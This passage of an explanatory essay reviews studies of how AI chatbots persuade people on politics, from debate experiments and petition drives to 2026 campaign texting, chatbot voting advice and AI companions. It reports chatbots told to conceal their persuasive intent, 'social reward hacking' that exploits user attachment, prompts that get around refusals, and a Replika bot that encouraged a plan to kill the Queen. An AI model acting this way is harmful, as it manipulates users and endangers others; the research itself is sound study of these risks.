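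| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions, and they could win up to £1,000. The coaching tool showed them the AI's instructions, how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. After coaching, they made about 50% more claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. AI's lead over them in the table shrinks by only half a point because the two estimates use different AI conversations for comparison. When the debaters are compared only with AI in the same experiment, they trail by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after.

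No individual human was more persuasive than the average AI conversation. Among people who had opposed the position at the start, 48 percent supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with human persuaders, depending on the group. Human persuaders who said they relied more on stories, values or listening than on facts were no more persuasive than the others. This is further evidence that these methods don't have a general advantage on policy questions.

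Speed seems to explain most of the gap. The elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI systems wrote nearly 300 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

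Limiting AI also made people wait longer for replies and enjoy the conversation less. But ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much people had learned fell by about 12 points on a 0-100 scale, roughly twice as much as ratings of enjoyment or of feeling understood. Across humans and AI systems, those that made more claims persuaded more. After controlling for the number of claims, the researchers detected no difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI. This is good evidence that the amount of information matters, though proving it would require an experiment that varied only the number of claims.

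The figures also suggest diminishing returns. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, or about 0.17 per claim, compared with 0.3 in the earlier study. If each doubling of the number of claims adds the same amount, about 2.6 points, a chatbot would need 74 claims to gain the next 2.6, and few people would read them all in a quarter of an hour.

AI was more persuasive than people in these written exchanges, but writing favors AI. Canvassers usually work face to face, where they can talk faster than they type and the listener can see them. The experiments don't show whether AI would still be more persuasive than a canvasser talking to someone in person.

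### Persuasion in plain view

*Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*, Science Media Centre Spain's summary of both 2025 studies, attributes the chatbots' power less to psychological manipulation than to the many fact-based claims they make. James Vicary and Cambridge Analytica sold techniques that were supposed to work without people noticing, whereas a chatbot that lists reasons for a traffic charge works through statements its user can read, question and repeat to others.

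Open persuasion therefore calls for different protections than unconscious influence does, because fact-checkers can examine a transcript and opponents who see the arguments can reply to them. People with a good case can also use open persuasion, not only people with a bad one. If a chatbot's information is accurate, the people it persuades may end up better informed.

But open arguments can still mislead. A chatbot can leave out all the opposing arguments, and users mostly fail to notice its false claims. We also don't know why making more claims is more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may add a little, that a longer list is more likely to contain the one argument a person finds convincing, or that people take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. If the last explanation is right, looking well informed would make an AI more persuasive even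 if its arguments were poor, which is closer to manipulation.

A persuader can also hide its purpose while stating its arguments openly. In the petition experiments described next, the researchers told the chatbots not to reveal their intent to persuade.

### From opinions to actions

A changed opinion matters less if people don't act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments with 14,779 people in Britain who talked with AI about one of several real petitions, on topics like nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the welfare of pigs. To count as signing, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate page and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition.

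Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second, compared with conversations about an unrelated topic. In the first experiment, people also gave the organisation about 5 percent more of a cash bonus.

The approaches that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. A prompt to give facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures, at 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act did better, at 21.2 points, and a prompt that let the AI combine all the strategies did best, at 23.7.

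People who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign, because the correlations compare approaches rather than individuals, and every approach produced signatures. The correlations are also imprecise. With only 15 combinations, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the range is wider for the eight strategies. There is better evidence that the two effects appeared in different people. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in their American results, where opponents changed their preference and supporters became more willing to vote.

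This gives skeptics some comfort, because getting supporters to act is different from converting opponents. But a campaign can win by getting more of its own supporters to vote, and people who fear a small, committed following worry more about what its members might do than about average opinion.

Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study also compared AI with 18 human canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. After a conversation with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Those who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than people who had talked about something else, and those who talked with AI gave 21.3 pence more. AI raised both the share of people who gave and the amount they gave. The researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve, so facts can encourage action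 when they concern the action itself. The comparison slightly disadvantaged the canvassers, who normally raise money in person, but the study measured real donations rather than ratings of a message.

### Which objections the experiments answer

Skeptics can say that participants told the researchers what the researchers seemed to want to hear, which psychologists call a *demand effect*. The experiments provide fairly good evidence against this. In the 2026 contest, people did not know whether they were talking with a person or a machine, so a wish to please the researchers should have made both seem more persuasive. Some of AI's effect also lasted for months, and people gave up real money.

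In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI was neutral and that the purpose was to see how people and AI interact, although Nature Asia (2025) describes the participants as aware that the AI would try to persuade them. The explanation they were given made it harder to guess which answer the researchers wanted, but it may also have made them less wary. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, warning people that AI may be trying to persuade them cut its effect by about half, so an openly partisan chatbot might be less persuasive than Lin and colleagues' was.

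These studies only partly answer the objection that stated intentions are not votes. In the peer review file of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), an earlier version of Lin and colleagues' paper, one referee noted that a supporter who moves from 100 to 98 has moved very little. The later figures on intended votes, and the share of opponents who switched sides in the 2026 study, show that some people moved much further. Petitions and donations are real behavior, but signing a petition takes a minute, the donated money was a bonus from the researchers, and none of these studies observed how anyone voted.

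Using paid volunteers is a bigger problem for estimating the size of the effects than for comparing persuaders. In the 2025 British study, adjusting the sample to match the population's age, sex and education barely changed the results. In the 2026 study, AI's lead was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined. But everyone in these studies had signed up for online research, and adjusting for age and education cannot correct for other ways they may differ from voters in a real campaign. Another referee in the same file pointed out that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments than those voters, who face distractions and may be cynical.

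The experiments do the least to address the objection that exposure was forced. Participants in the 2025 study could stop after two exchanges and still receive their fee, but on average they continued for seven exchanges and nine minutes. This suggests that people will tolerate a political conversation with AI once it has begun. But the participants had already set the time aside for paid work, and none of the experiments measured how many people would have started the conversation without pay.

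## Reaching people and holding their attention

A chatbot can persuade only the people who talk with it, and few people set out to discuss politics with a campaign's software. Skeptics therefore expect even a very persuasive AI system to change few votes. Their argument splits Zaller's reception step into two parts, reaching people and getting them to take part:

people persuaded = number reached × share who engage × effect on those who engage.

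Suppose a campaign texts a million voters. If 1 percent reply and the conversation wins over 5 percent of those, the campaign gains 500 votes. An advertisement would gain as many if the same million people watched it and it won over only 0.05 percent of them. When one person in a hundred engages, a conversation has to be a hundred times as persuasive as the advertisement to win as many votes.

### The price of a conversation

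Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and four colleagues estimated what it costs to get people to engage in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They began with two survey experiments comparing chatbots with campaign videos when people are paying attention.

In the first experiment, 5,198 Americans considered whether immigrants living in the country illegally should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Some watched a three-minute video in which a teacher argued for this, and others chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Compared with an unrelated video, both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether it called itself a human or an AI.

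The second experiment, with 5,267 people, covered three issues. It used real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds and a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The chatbot again did no better than the video, and it did slightly worse on one of two measures.

The researchers then tried to find people who would talk with a chatbot outside a survey. They advertised on Meta's platforms, first offering no payment and then $1, and calculated the cost of hiring people on Prolific, a website for paid research participants. To estimate the cost per person persuaded, they assumed each conversation had the 5-point effect from the five-week follow-up.

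| Way of recruiting | Conversations in the trial | Cost per conversation | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, no payment | 55 | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement, $1 payment | 102 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | No separate trial | $2.39 | $48 |

Running the model cost about five cents per conversation, so nearly all the money went to getting people to talk. Conversations could also be very short. Of the 102 people who wrote to the chatbot for $1, only 73 wrote a second message.

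For comparison, Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of persuading someone with a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey experiment would remain in real life. The median answer was 14 percent and the lowest was 1 percent. The researchers used the lowest, which reduced the effect from 5 points to 0.05. At $50 per thousand showings, each person persuaded would cost

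$0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100.

Chatbots look cheaper than advertisements only because the researchers discounted the advertisements' effect by 99 percent and didn't discount the chatbots' effect at all. If they had used the median expert's answer instead, the advertisement would cost about $7 per person persuaded, roughly a seventh of the lowest chatbot figure. The chatbots' effect probably needs some discount too, since the researchers found people from Prolific more willing to engage than people from Meta.

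Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots did not yet have much more potential for mass persuasion than existing methods, mainly because advertisements are easier to scale. Prolific has only about 110,000 active American users, enough for about 5,500 votes. On Meta, fewer than 1 percent of the people who saw the paid offer sent two messages. The researchers estimated that showing the offer to 130 million adults would produce about 57,000 votes, while a month of YouTube advertisements to 42 million people would produce 21,000.

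Those last two figures don't support the conclusion very well, because the two methods gain almost the same number of votes per person shown an advertisement. YouTube has a clear advantage only if its advertisements work better than the researchers assumed. With the median expert's discount, the same month would produce about 294,000 votes.

The estimate dates from 2025, and no newer one seems to have replaced it. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* still cites it for the cost of getting voters to engage. The part about persuasion is the most out of date. In the second experiment, the chatbot wrote a median of 281 words per conversation, about as many as the AI systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study wrote in a single message. Its instructions also stressed listening and building rapport, which later research found less effective than supplying facts. A 2026 chatbot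 would probably persuade more of the people it talked with, but a better model would not by itself get more people to click on an advertisement.

### Texting voters in the 2026 midterms

Before the November 2026 midterm elections, some American campaigns tried a cheaper way to start conversations with voters. Their AI systems texted voters and chatted with anyone who replied, using material the campaign had approved.

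CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* quotes Marty Santalucia, a partner at the Democratic firm Vector Political, as saying that the firm had sent over 3 million texts and had over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 per hundred texts. The firm sells the service, but a client reported a similar rate. The campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people, or 1.7 percent, had a conversation.

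To estimate the votes gained, we have to assume an effect. Rand told AFP that about one in 25 participants in Lin and colleagues' American experiment had switched their stated vote, according to The Straits Times' *AI chatbots can influence voters, studies show*. If 4 in 100 of Vector's conversations did the same,

35,000 × 0.04 = 1,400 people

would have switched, or about one for every 2,100 texts. This is probably generous. Across all of Lin and colleagues' American participants, a conversation raised a candidate's share of intended votes by only 1.4 to 2.1 points, which would give about 500 to 700 votes. For comparison, Kalla and Broockman's best guess for ordinary campaign contact was one vote per 800 people contacted.

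Some conversations may have been much longer than the average. Santalucia said that 10 to 20 percent of those who replied stayed in the conversation for at least an hour, which would be 3,500 to 7,000 people. An hour of texting can include long gaps, so these people did not necessarily read more than participants in the experiments. If they did read more, the campaign held their attention for longer than any advertisement could.

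Campaigns can also benefit from conversations that persuade nobody. Convos.ai, which supplies the technology, scores each voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (a supporter ready to work on the campaign), so the campaign knows whom to contact again. Parsi planned to have human callers follow up, and he personally called many of the voters who disagreed with him.

A month after the election, nobody seems to have published a randomized trial of AI texting. Post-election polls can't replace one. WSHU's *Poll finds voters concerned about AI-altered political content* (2026) reports that more than half of voters polled in Connecticut, New York and New Jersey believed they had seen political content made partly with AI, and more than seven in ten were concerned about misleading AI content. The poll didn't measure whether such content changed their votes.

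A trial should randomize people after they reply, as Kalla and Broockman's canvassing design does. The AI system would wait for a reply, then randomly start either a political conversation or an unrelated one. Detecting a 4-point effect would then take only about 5,000 people who replied and later answered a survey. If a campaign instead texted a random half of its list, people who never replied would dilute the effect to one vote per 2,100 texts, and detecting it would take more than 30 million people. Randomizing after the reply would measure how persuasive the conversations are, and the reply rate would measure how many people they reach.

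### How many people ask a chatbot about an election

The texting firms have to interrupt people, while some chatbot users bring up elections themselves. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) surveyed 5,273 adults in mid-October and found that 8 percent were using chatbots to get election information. Most of these users wanted to know where candidates stood or to check something they had heard. Forty percent of the users, or about 3 percent of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote.

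A study by researchers at Yale University found a much higher figure. About 2,500 people in 35 states with Senate races used ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini in an experiment during October, and 36 percent asked for help choosing a candidate, Asharq Al-Awsat reports. The two results are compatible, for two reasons:

- Pew surveyed adults in general, about half of whom use chatbots at all. The Yale study included only people who used one at least weekly.
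- Pew asked what people had done on their own. The Yale participants were already using a chatbot as part of a study, so their answers can't show how many people would start such a conversation at home.

Yale's 36 percent is therefore best compared with Pew's 40 percent among people who already use chatbots for election information. Together, these findings suggest that few people consult a chatbot about an election, but more than a third of the people who consult one want help deciding.

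Other surveys give different totals, partly because they word the question differently. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from a technology policy centre at Princeton University, cites estimates from Pew's 8 percent to 40 percent in a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. The higher figure counts anyone who used AI for at least one election task, and it was 28 percent two weeks earlier, according to the news site Lebanon24. A late rise in use may therefore also explain some of the gap.

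Politics makes up only about half a percent of American conversations with Claude, close to the share for home furnishing, according to Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*. The political share rose by about 20 percent in states that held primaries in May.

Even modest use adds up to far more people than the texting firms reached. We can apply the same 4-in-100 assumption to Pew's figures, using a US population of roughly 260 million adults.

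| People who talked with AI about the election | Number | People who would switch at 4 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Vector Political's conversations | 35,000 | 1,400 |
| Adults who wanted suggestions on how to vote | 8.3 million | 330,000 |
| Adults who wanted any election information | 21 million | 830,000 |

The last two rows show an upper limit on the danger, not an estimate of what happened in 2026. They are based on the assumptions that every chatbot argued for the same side as hard as those in the experiments did, and that everyone who switched then voted.

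### What chatbots told the people who asked

Researchers found no evidence that chatbots pushed users in one direction in 2026. In the Princeton study, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races asked it set questions from their own accounts in the last days before the election. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. When it could use its memory of the user, its answers leaned slightly more towards that user's party, by 0.10 standard deviations. This is closer to the reinforcement that Klapper described than to conversion, and leanings in opposite directions would largely cancel out in the national vote.

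When the researchers repeated the questions a week after the election, ChatGPT named a candidate as the better match in 34 of 616 answers, according to CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026). Most of those answers favored Democrats. OpenAI had evidently not settled on one policy for all circumstances, and users had no easy way to notice the change.

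ChatGPT suggested candidates more often in longer conversations. In the Yale study, it did so in 79 percent of conversations in which users had shared their political views and asked for a recommendation. Claude did so in 40 percent, and Grok and Gemini fell in between. The Princeton questions mentioned at most one priority, such as the cost of living, which may explain why ChatGPT rarely named a candidate in response. The Yale researchers also point out that a chatbot's questions affect what users reveal, and therefore whom it later recommends. They did not measure whether the suggestions were accurate or changed anyone's vote.

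The supplier of a model matters because models from different companies can favor different parties when forced to choose. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes a test in which researchers told the models behind two chatbots to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races. Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92 percent of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97 percent. The public versions declined the same request, though the lead researcher said that simple prompts could get around this.

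Campaigns can try to influence chatbots' answers without buying anyone's attention. Strategists have begun publishing more material in formats that chatbots are more likely to use, such as bullet points, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a test of a Georgia Senate race in which Democrat Jon Ossoff's clear, well-annotated issue pages received more citations than his Republican opponent's. But a campaign controls only part of what a chatbot reads, and its rival can improve its website too.

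### When the audience starts the conversation

The exposure argument is still a good reason to doubt that an outsider, such as a campaign or a foreign propagandist, can use AI to persuade many people. AI has made conversations almost free, but the outsider still has to pay to reach people, and about 99 in 100 ignore the invitation to chat. A more persuasive model would help, but getting ten times as many replies would multiply the total effect by ten.

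The argument is much weaker for a company whose users come to it. Millions of people discussed politics with AI in 2026 without being paid, so skeptics can't say that people will do it only for money. NPR reports that one West Virginia voter spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. People who ask for help also want an answer, so they may take in more of what they read than someone who gets an unexpected text.

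The remaining part of the argument is that users choose the subject as well as the chatbot. A company that wanted to change minds about a zoning rule would have to wait for someone to ask about it, or raise it in an unrelated conversation and risk annoying the user. The people who ask are also unrepresentative of voters. Pew found that 11 percent of adults under 50 used chatbots for election information, compared with 4 percent of older adults. People who know little about politics are the least likely to use voter guides, according to Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*. They may also be the least likely to ask a chatbot about an election.

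This limit depends on people's habits, which can change quickly, although 63 percent of adults in Verasight's March 2026 poll, *Views on AI in elections*, were uncomfortable with letting a chatbot help them choose a candidate. But some people now see AI answers without seeking them out. Pew's 8 percent may leave out those who read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which 65 percent of Americans say they see at least sometimes. A summary can't answer objections as a conversation can, so its effect on each reader is probably smaller, but it reaches people who were only looking up a candidate's name.

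## Trusted relationships as a channel of persuasion

Few people ask a chatbot about politics, but most hear about politics from friends and relatives. The researchers who developed the minimal effects thesis thought that mass media converted few people directly and that people who knew each other did much of the persuading. If they were right, an AI system might have more influence as a trusted companion than as a campaign's messenger.

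### The two-step flow

The theory that became known as the *two-step flow* came out of the Erie County interviews of 1940, in which conversation had seemed to matter more than the media. Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet suggested that political ideas first reach *opinion leaders*, who follow the news closely and pass the ideas on to friends, relatives and colleagues, along with their own interpretation.

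Lazarsfeld had found the pattern by accident, so he and Elihu Katz designed a second study to examine it. For *Personal Influence* (1955), their team interviewed more than 700 women in Decatur, Illinois, about how they chose groceries, clothes and films and how they formed opinions on public affairs. When a woman named someone who had influenced her, the researchers tried to interview that person too. Who influenced whom depended on the subject. Studies from this period found, for example, that young women led older women in fashion and that husbands influenced their wives' politics.

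In *Media Sociology*, Gitlin called the two-step flow the most influential theory in its field but thought the evidence for it was weak. By the Decatur team's own count, women remembered no personal contact in 58 percent of their changes of opinion on public affairs, and the mass media were often behind those changes. Memory is also unreliable, since a woman might recall a neighbor's remark and forget the broadcast that prompted it. Simply Psychology's *Two-Step Flow Theory Of Media Communication* adds that the model is too simple because people now get media directly and through many channels.

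All research that only observes friends also has trouble separating influence from resemblance. People choose friends who resemble them, and friends live in similar surroundings, so they would often agree even if they never influenced each other. Experiments can separate the two, and the largest ones on personal ties have been about voter turnout.

### Reminders from friends

*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment on American Facebook users on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. Nearly all of the 61 million users saw a reminder to vote with pictures of friends who had clicked a button to say they had voted. A small random group saw the reminder without the pictures, and another saw no reminder. The reminder with pictures raised turnout by about 0.4 percentage points, while the one without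 them had no detectable effect.

The reminder also influenced people who had not seen it. The researchers estimated that it directly led about 60,000 people to vote and indirectly led another 280,000 to vote through their friends. Nearly all of the indirect effect passed between close friends, who probably also met in person.

Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election. Their messages raised recipients' turnout by 0.24 points (interval 0.03 to 0.44). Each close friend who was assigned the reminder also raised a person's own turnout by about 0.10 points. People had about five close friends on average, so the effect through friends was

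5 × 0.10 = 0.5 points,

or about twice the direct effect. The researchers estimated that the messages produced 270,000 extra votes in all, two thirds of them through friends. These are large totals from tiny effects, since even the combined effect was less than one extra vote per hundred people.

A text from a friend may do much more than a Facebook banner. Schein, Vafa and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Turnout*, studied an app called Outvote, whose users picked contacts from their phones and texted them to encourage them to vote. During the 2018 midterm campaign, the app skipped a random 5 percent of the contacts in each longer list. Many users gave up before they reached the end of their list, and some later went back to people whom the app had skipped. The researchers therefore had to work out the effect of a text in two steps:

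1. Turnout was 78.9 percent among contacts whom the app had not skipped and 75.9 percent among those it had, a difference of 3.0 points.
2. The share who received a text differed between these groups by only 25.4 percentage points. If the texts caused the whole difference in turnout, the effect on people who received one because of the random assignment was 3.02 ÷ 0.254, or about 11.9 points.

Adjusting for characteristics such as age and past voting lowered the estimate to 8.3 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 15.3. Texts from organisations raise turnout by about 0.44 points on average.

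The wording probably doesn't explain the difference, because about 98 percent of the messages were the app's standard text or a slight variation on it, such as a reminder that election day was coming. The researchers suggest that people respond more to someone they know, or feel some pressure not to disappoint a friend. People may also pay more attention to a text from a friend than to one from an unknown number, in which case part of the benefit comes from reception.

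The result was weaker when the team repeated the study in 2020. *Assessing the Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Turnout*, a follow-up by Schein, Blei and Green with the same main title as the first paper, reports an effect of 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.3 to 6.7. Turnout was unusually high that year, so friends had fewer people left to mobilize. Averaging the two results, with more weight on the more precise one, gives an effect of about 4 points, with an interval from roughly 0 to 8.

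None of these experiments measured whether people changed their opinions. Most people who are reminded to vote already approve of voting, but to accept an argument for a new tax, they may have to admit they were wrong. Someone could vote to avoid disappointing a friend without changing which candidate they choose.

### Five months with online creators

The nearest thing to a long experiment on trust and political opinion concerns social media creators. Their followers often develop *parasocial relationships* with them, meaning lasting emotional bonds that the creator does not return. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five creators from August to December 2024. Depending on the group, the creators were:

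- progressives who mainly discussed politics
- progressives who mostly made videos about other things, such as food or fashion, and occasionally covered a policy issue
- people who almost never mentioned politics, as a comparison

The main results come from participants who could earn $20 on each of nine quizzes about the creators' non-political content. On average, they watched 11 to 15 videos by each creator, or about 55 to 75 in total. Around the election, people who followed either kind of progressive creator held more liberal policy views than the comparison group by about 0.1 standard deviations, or 3 points on a 0-100 scale with a standard deviation of 30. In January, they still favored liberal over conservative causes by about 10 percentage points more than the comparison group when choosing where to donate. Those who followed the political creators were also several points more likely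 to say they had voted for Kamala Harris. Turnout did not change, whereas reminders are usually expected to change turnout rather than views or vote choice.

Trust may explain some of the effect. The mostly apolitical creators changed policy views about as much as the political ones did, even though they made far fewer political videos. Their followers also rated them as more informative and trustworthy. The effects were largest among participants who felt most connected to their creators. Similar messages sent by text and email generally had smaller effects.

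However, the researchers could not randomly assign people to feel connected. Someone who already found a creator's politics appealing might both feel more connected to the creator and change their views more. The text messages also demanded less attention than the videos. And the comparison group became more conservative during the study, perhaps from spending more time on right-leaning social media, and this shift widened the gap.

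The study is still better evidence than the turnout experiments that a familiar figure can influence political opinions over months. The influence was modest and came from five creators together. A chatbot can answer each follower, which these creators mostly couldn't do.

### What a relationship might supply

Relationships could help a persuader in at least four ways, which the experiments above largely mix together.

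| What a relationship supplies | In a close friend | In an AI companion |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in motives | The friend has usually shown goodwill over years | It may seem to want nothing, although its maker has commercial interests |
| Knowledge of the person | The friend has seen how the person lives | It can store years of conversation but sees little outside them |
| Repeated contact | Time and patience limit it | It is available at any hour |
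| The wish to keep the bond | The person may fear disappointing or losing the friend | The person may fear losing the companion, but has less reason to fear its disapproval |

Trust in an AI system's motives seems to affect how persuasive it is. Orchinik and Rand found that a warning about a system's possible motives roughly halved its persuasive effect. An AI companion that had earned a user's trust might avoid that loss, though the experiment doesn't show that extra trust would make it more persuasive than usual.

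Knowing the person looks less promising as a way to persuade them, because giving chatbots personal data has increased their effect by less than half a point. Repeated contact could matter much more if an AI companion renewed its influence before the earlier effect wore off. Simon and Altay accept that a system that never tires might have an advantage over a human persuader, but they know of no good evidence that it does.

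The wish to keep the bond is the hardest factor to judge. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that many people who treat ChatGPT as a companion work to preserve it. When an update changes how the companion behaves, they may write new instructions for it or recreate it on another company's platform. This suggests that they care about losing it. But a user who can rewrite a companion's instructions can also tell it to stop talking about politics, which is harder to do with a friend.

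AI can persuade people without having a relationship with them. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI systems persuaded strangers in about 15 minutes, mostly by supplying information. It is still unclear whether an AI companion giving the same information would have a larger or longer-lasting effect.

### Do couples convert each other?

Simon and Altay argue that even a close bond would give AI little political influence. Their main evidence is about long-term romantic partners, who have some of the closest relationships people form and plenty of time to persuade each other.

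Partners tend to agree about politics mostly because people choose partners who already share their views. Some research finds that couples become slightly more alike over time. This does not clearly show that one partner persuades the other, because couples also come to share an income, children or a house, which can move both partners' views in the same direction. If people rarely adopt the politics of someone they live with, Simon and Altay doubt that they would adopt a chatbot's. They expect AI systems to adjust to their users instead, which would reinforce existing views.

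They add that people stay vigilant within a relationship and still hear other views, and that those who grow attached to a chatbot know it is artificial. In Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026), a long-time user of the companion app Replika likewise says that people like her are "lonely, not stupid" and know what they are getting into.

Knowing that a companion is artificial may not protect people much, since labeling messages as AI-written has hardly reduced their effect. The argument about couples is stronger, but it has three weaknesses.

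First, when most couples agree from the start, a small average change can hide a lot of persuasion among the rest. Suppose that 80 of 100 couples already agree, and that one partner converts the other in 5 of the remaining 20. The share of couples who agree rises only from 80 to 85 percent, even though a quarter of the couples who disagreed now agree.

Second, partners influence each other in both directions. If wives convert husbands as often as husbands convert wives, couples become more alike but neither political party gains votes. A company's chatbot could push millions of users in the same direction without their views changing its output.

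Third, partners usually argue as equals and may avoid politics to keep the peace, whereas people consult an adviser because they think the adviser knows more. The same belief may partly explain the old finding that husbands influenced their wives' politics, if wives in the 1940s treated their husbands as better informed. A doctor or a financial adviser may therefore be a better comparison for a chatbot than a spouse.

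The comparison with advisers is also limited, because people who trust a doctor about their blood pressure don't necessarily trust the same doctor about immigration. Users can also choose a chatbot as they choose a partner. In three experiments in *People Affiliate more with AI that Resemble to Themselves*, participants felt more affinity for language models instructed to mirror their psychological traits. If people also prefer companions that agree with them politically, they may abandon one that argues with them.

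The evidence about couples is therefore a good reason to doubt that closeness alone changes people's minds, but it is weaker evidence about an AI companion that people also rely on for answers.

### What researchers know about AI companions

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues discuss the longer-term risk in *Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025). Developers often treat a user's preferences as fixed and try to satisfy them, but a long relationship can change what the user wants. A system trained to keep people talking might learn to exploit their attachment. Kirk and colleagues call this "social reward hacking". They use *socioaffective alignment* to mean designing AI to support a user's interests while the relationship changes both the user and the system's behavior. The paper is a theoretical argument and does not measure how persuasive AI companions are.

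Two trials have followed people for four weeks:

- *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025) assigned 981 people to different kinds of conversation with a chatbot, by text or voice. Those who used it more reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused either, since lonely people may choose to use a chatbot more.
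- *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk and colleagues, 2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users. People enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less as the weeks passed, but showed growing signs of attachment and more interest in future AI companionship.

The second trial is better evidence that a chatbot's design can create attachment, because the researchers controlled the design. It also suggests that attachment can grow while enjoyment falls, so people might keep using a companion even as they enjoy it less. Neither trial was designed to change anyone's politics, and no published trial seems to have measured political persuasion by an AI companion over months.

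Studies of short conversations show that AI can change opinions, the companion trials show that people can become attached to AI, and the experiment with creators suggests that trust helps a familiar figure persuade. Nobody has yet tested whether these effects combine. They could work against each other if people turn to a companion for comfort and resent political arguments from it.

A trial could test this by giving people the same chatbot for several months and randomly varying whether it tries to form a relationship and whether it occasionally argues for a position on an unfamiliar policy. If the arguments changed opinions more in the relationship-seeking version, the relationship would be adding to persuasion. Researchers should also measure opinions after the chatbot stops raising the subject, since changes in opinion may fade more slowly while people keep talking to a companion.

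### Strong influence over a few people

Simon and Altay describe intense bonds with AI as outliers, although they expect the number to grow. The rarity of these bonds is a good argument against mass conversion, which would require most people to have such a bond and most AI companions to push in the same direction, but it does little to rule out strong influence over a small group.

Suppose that 1 percent of adults depend heavily on an AI companion, and that the companion could win a tenth of them over to an extreme cause. In a trial with 10,000 ordinary adults, this would affect about ten people and raise support for the cause by 0.1 percentage points, far too little to detect. A trial with 2,000 heavy users, half of them in a control group, would show a difference of 10 points, well above the margin of error of at most about 4.4 points. Researchers would therefore need to study heavy users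 directly, though for ethical reasons they would have to test persuasion on a harmless opinion.

This kind of influence may be more likely than mass conversion. A lonely person may have fewer friends to contradict what an AI companion tells them. If Mercier is right that people join sects and violent movements mainly for company and status, a companion could supply some of the company that a group would otherwise offer. It may also be enough for the companion to encourage an idea the user already has, without introducing a new belief.

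One criminal case illustrates this. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Prosecutors said that he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a Replika companion chatbot, which had encouraged him when he described his plan. But he had been looking for a way to get close to the royal family before he started using Replika, and he was seriously mentally ill, so we can't tell whether he would have acted without it.

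Cases like this show that a companion can reinforce a dangerous idea, but not how often companions do this or how often they talk someone out of one. Companies could also reduce the risk by training companions to challenge violent plans. Strong influence over a few people is the more plausible political danger from AI companions, but nobody has measured how large it is.
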